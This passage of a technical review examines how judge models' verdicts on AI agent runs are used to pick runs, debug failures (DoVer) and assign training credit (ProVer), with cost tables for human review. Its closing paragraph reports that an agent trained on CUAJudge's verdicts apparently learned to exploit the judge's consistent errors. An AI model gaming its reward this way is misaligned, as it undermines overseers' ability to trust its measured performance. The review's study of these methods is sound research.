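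This differs slightly from the advantage used so far, because *Q** and *V** include the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the example, the average score over the trained agent's choices is +0.13 instead of zero.

The proof also assumes that training found the best possible policy and that the developer has the exact reference model. Companies rarely release that model, so Oh and colleagues mostly used public base models instead. In a controlled test on Sokoban puzzles, where they had the true reference model, the score picked a successful run out of 128 for all 64 puzzles. With a base model, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points.

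The score was used to choose among eight runs per task on four sets of agent tasks. For a 9-billion-parameter agent, the chosen runs succeeded 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 54.9% for the best of the trained judges. A perfect choice would have reached 67.5%. The 62.1% figure uses the best way of combining the scores for each task, which overstates the method's performance, but a single fixed way also beat the alternatives.

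The score did less well at predicting whether customer-service runs in a retail setting would succeed. Given one success and one failure by the same agent, it ranked them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Oh and colleagues tested the score only for judging runs. As a training reward, it would presumably push the agent further in the direction earlier training had taken it.

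### Testing a diagnosis after the run has failed

If the developer already knows that a run failed, there is no risk of a false alarm on a good run. A wrong verdict then wastes computation but can't turn a success into a failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses verdicts this way to debug teams of agents.

DoVer splits a failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan. For each attempt, a model suggests which step went wrong and rewrites the plan or the instruction at that point. The system restores the situation just before the step, applies the change and reruns the team, three times in all.

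With GPT-4o, 18% of DoVer's corrected reruns succeeded on the two harder sets of web tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues also tested two methods that tried to improve the final answer after the run, and neither repaired any of the 26 failures it was tested on. But without a comparison with unchanged reruns, it is unclear how many of DoVer's successes came from the corrections rather than from a second try.

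The reruns also show which diagnoses were wrong. In one case, the model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened it. The team followed the new instruction to open the file and failed again, which refuted the diagnosis.

Between 29% and 67% of the tests on web tasks were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three tasks that had been inconclusive.

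### ProVer: checking the judge's proposals during training

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. Its method, ProVer, starts with eight attempts at the same task, of which one to three succeeded. A judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four steps that may have made the difference.

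ProVer then runs eight continuations from just before the segment and eight from just after it. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's advantage. If the estimate is positive, ProVer adds it to the GRPO credit of the steps in the segment. Otherwise the proposal has no effect.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeeded. In the version of GRPO used here, every step in a successful run gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If two of the eight continuations that start before the segment succeed, and six of the eight that start after it succeed, the steps in the segment get 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25.

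The check is noisy. If a segment makes no difference and the chance of success is 0.5 throughout, the estimate will be positive 40% of the time. Because ProVer ignores negative estimates, these errors don't cancel, and a useless segment gets an average bonus of about 0.10. This bonus is small compared with the credit that every step in a successful run already receives.

The table compares success rates, in percent, for a 4-billion-parameter agent. SearchQA is a set of questions that the agent answers by searching for documents.

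| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as ProVer | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| A judge's step verdicts used directly as credit | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| Random segments, checked by continuations | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Judge's segments, checked by continuations (ProVer) | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

On ALFWorld and SearchQA, the agent did best when the judge chose the segment and its credit was based on the continuations. On WebShop, using the judge's verdicts directly worked just as well. These results are again averages over three evaluations rather than three training runs.

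The judge was better than chance at finding useful segments. On SearchQA, the estimate was positive for 63% of the segments the judge proposed, compared with 20% of random segments. But replacing GPT-5.4-mini with the more capable full GPT-5.4 as the judge lowered the trained agent's score in all three environments.

### How much error each use can tolerate

| Use of the verdict | Cost of a false alarm on a good run or step | When acting on the verdict pays |
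|---|---|---|
| Hold an action for a person to check | A delay and the cost of the check | The harm prevented exceeds the cost of all the checks |
| Restart the run | A lost success, if the restart fails | Restarts succeed more often than the flagged runs would have |
| Choose between finished runs | A lost success, if the other run failed | The judge flags failures more often than successes on the same task |
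| Propose a segment for extra training credit | Wasted continuations, or a small undeserved bonus | The judge finds useful segments often enough to repay the continuations |

The more a mistake would cost, the more false alarms are acceptable when holding an action for review. Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop $200 and a human check costs $5. Checking flagged refunds saves money if more than one in 40 is wrong, so up to 97.5% of the alarms can be false. But if the same judge checked every step, even a false-alarm rate of 2% per step would interrupt 73% of flawless 64-step runs at least once. It makes sense to reserve these checks for the few actions that the agent can't undo.

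These differences explain how Scout's judgments and ProVer's proposals could help even though judges' labels made poor restart points. The labels in Shen and colleagues' study were better than random guesses, but restarting from them wasted that information because the judges also flagged most of the successful runs. Scout compares runs that have all finished, so a harsh judge does no harm if it is equally harsh on the alternatives. ProVer's judge is told which runs succeeded, and ProVer tests the judge's proposal with fresh continuations before it affects training.

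When verdicts go into training without such a check, the kind of error matters as much as the number. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of steps, which may be why JEV's imperfect hindsight scores still trained a better agent. If the errors are consistent, the agent can instead learn to exploit them, as the agent trained on CUAJudge's verdicts seems to have done.
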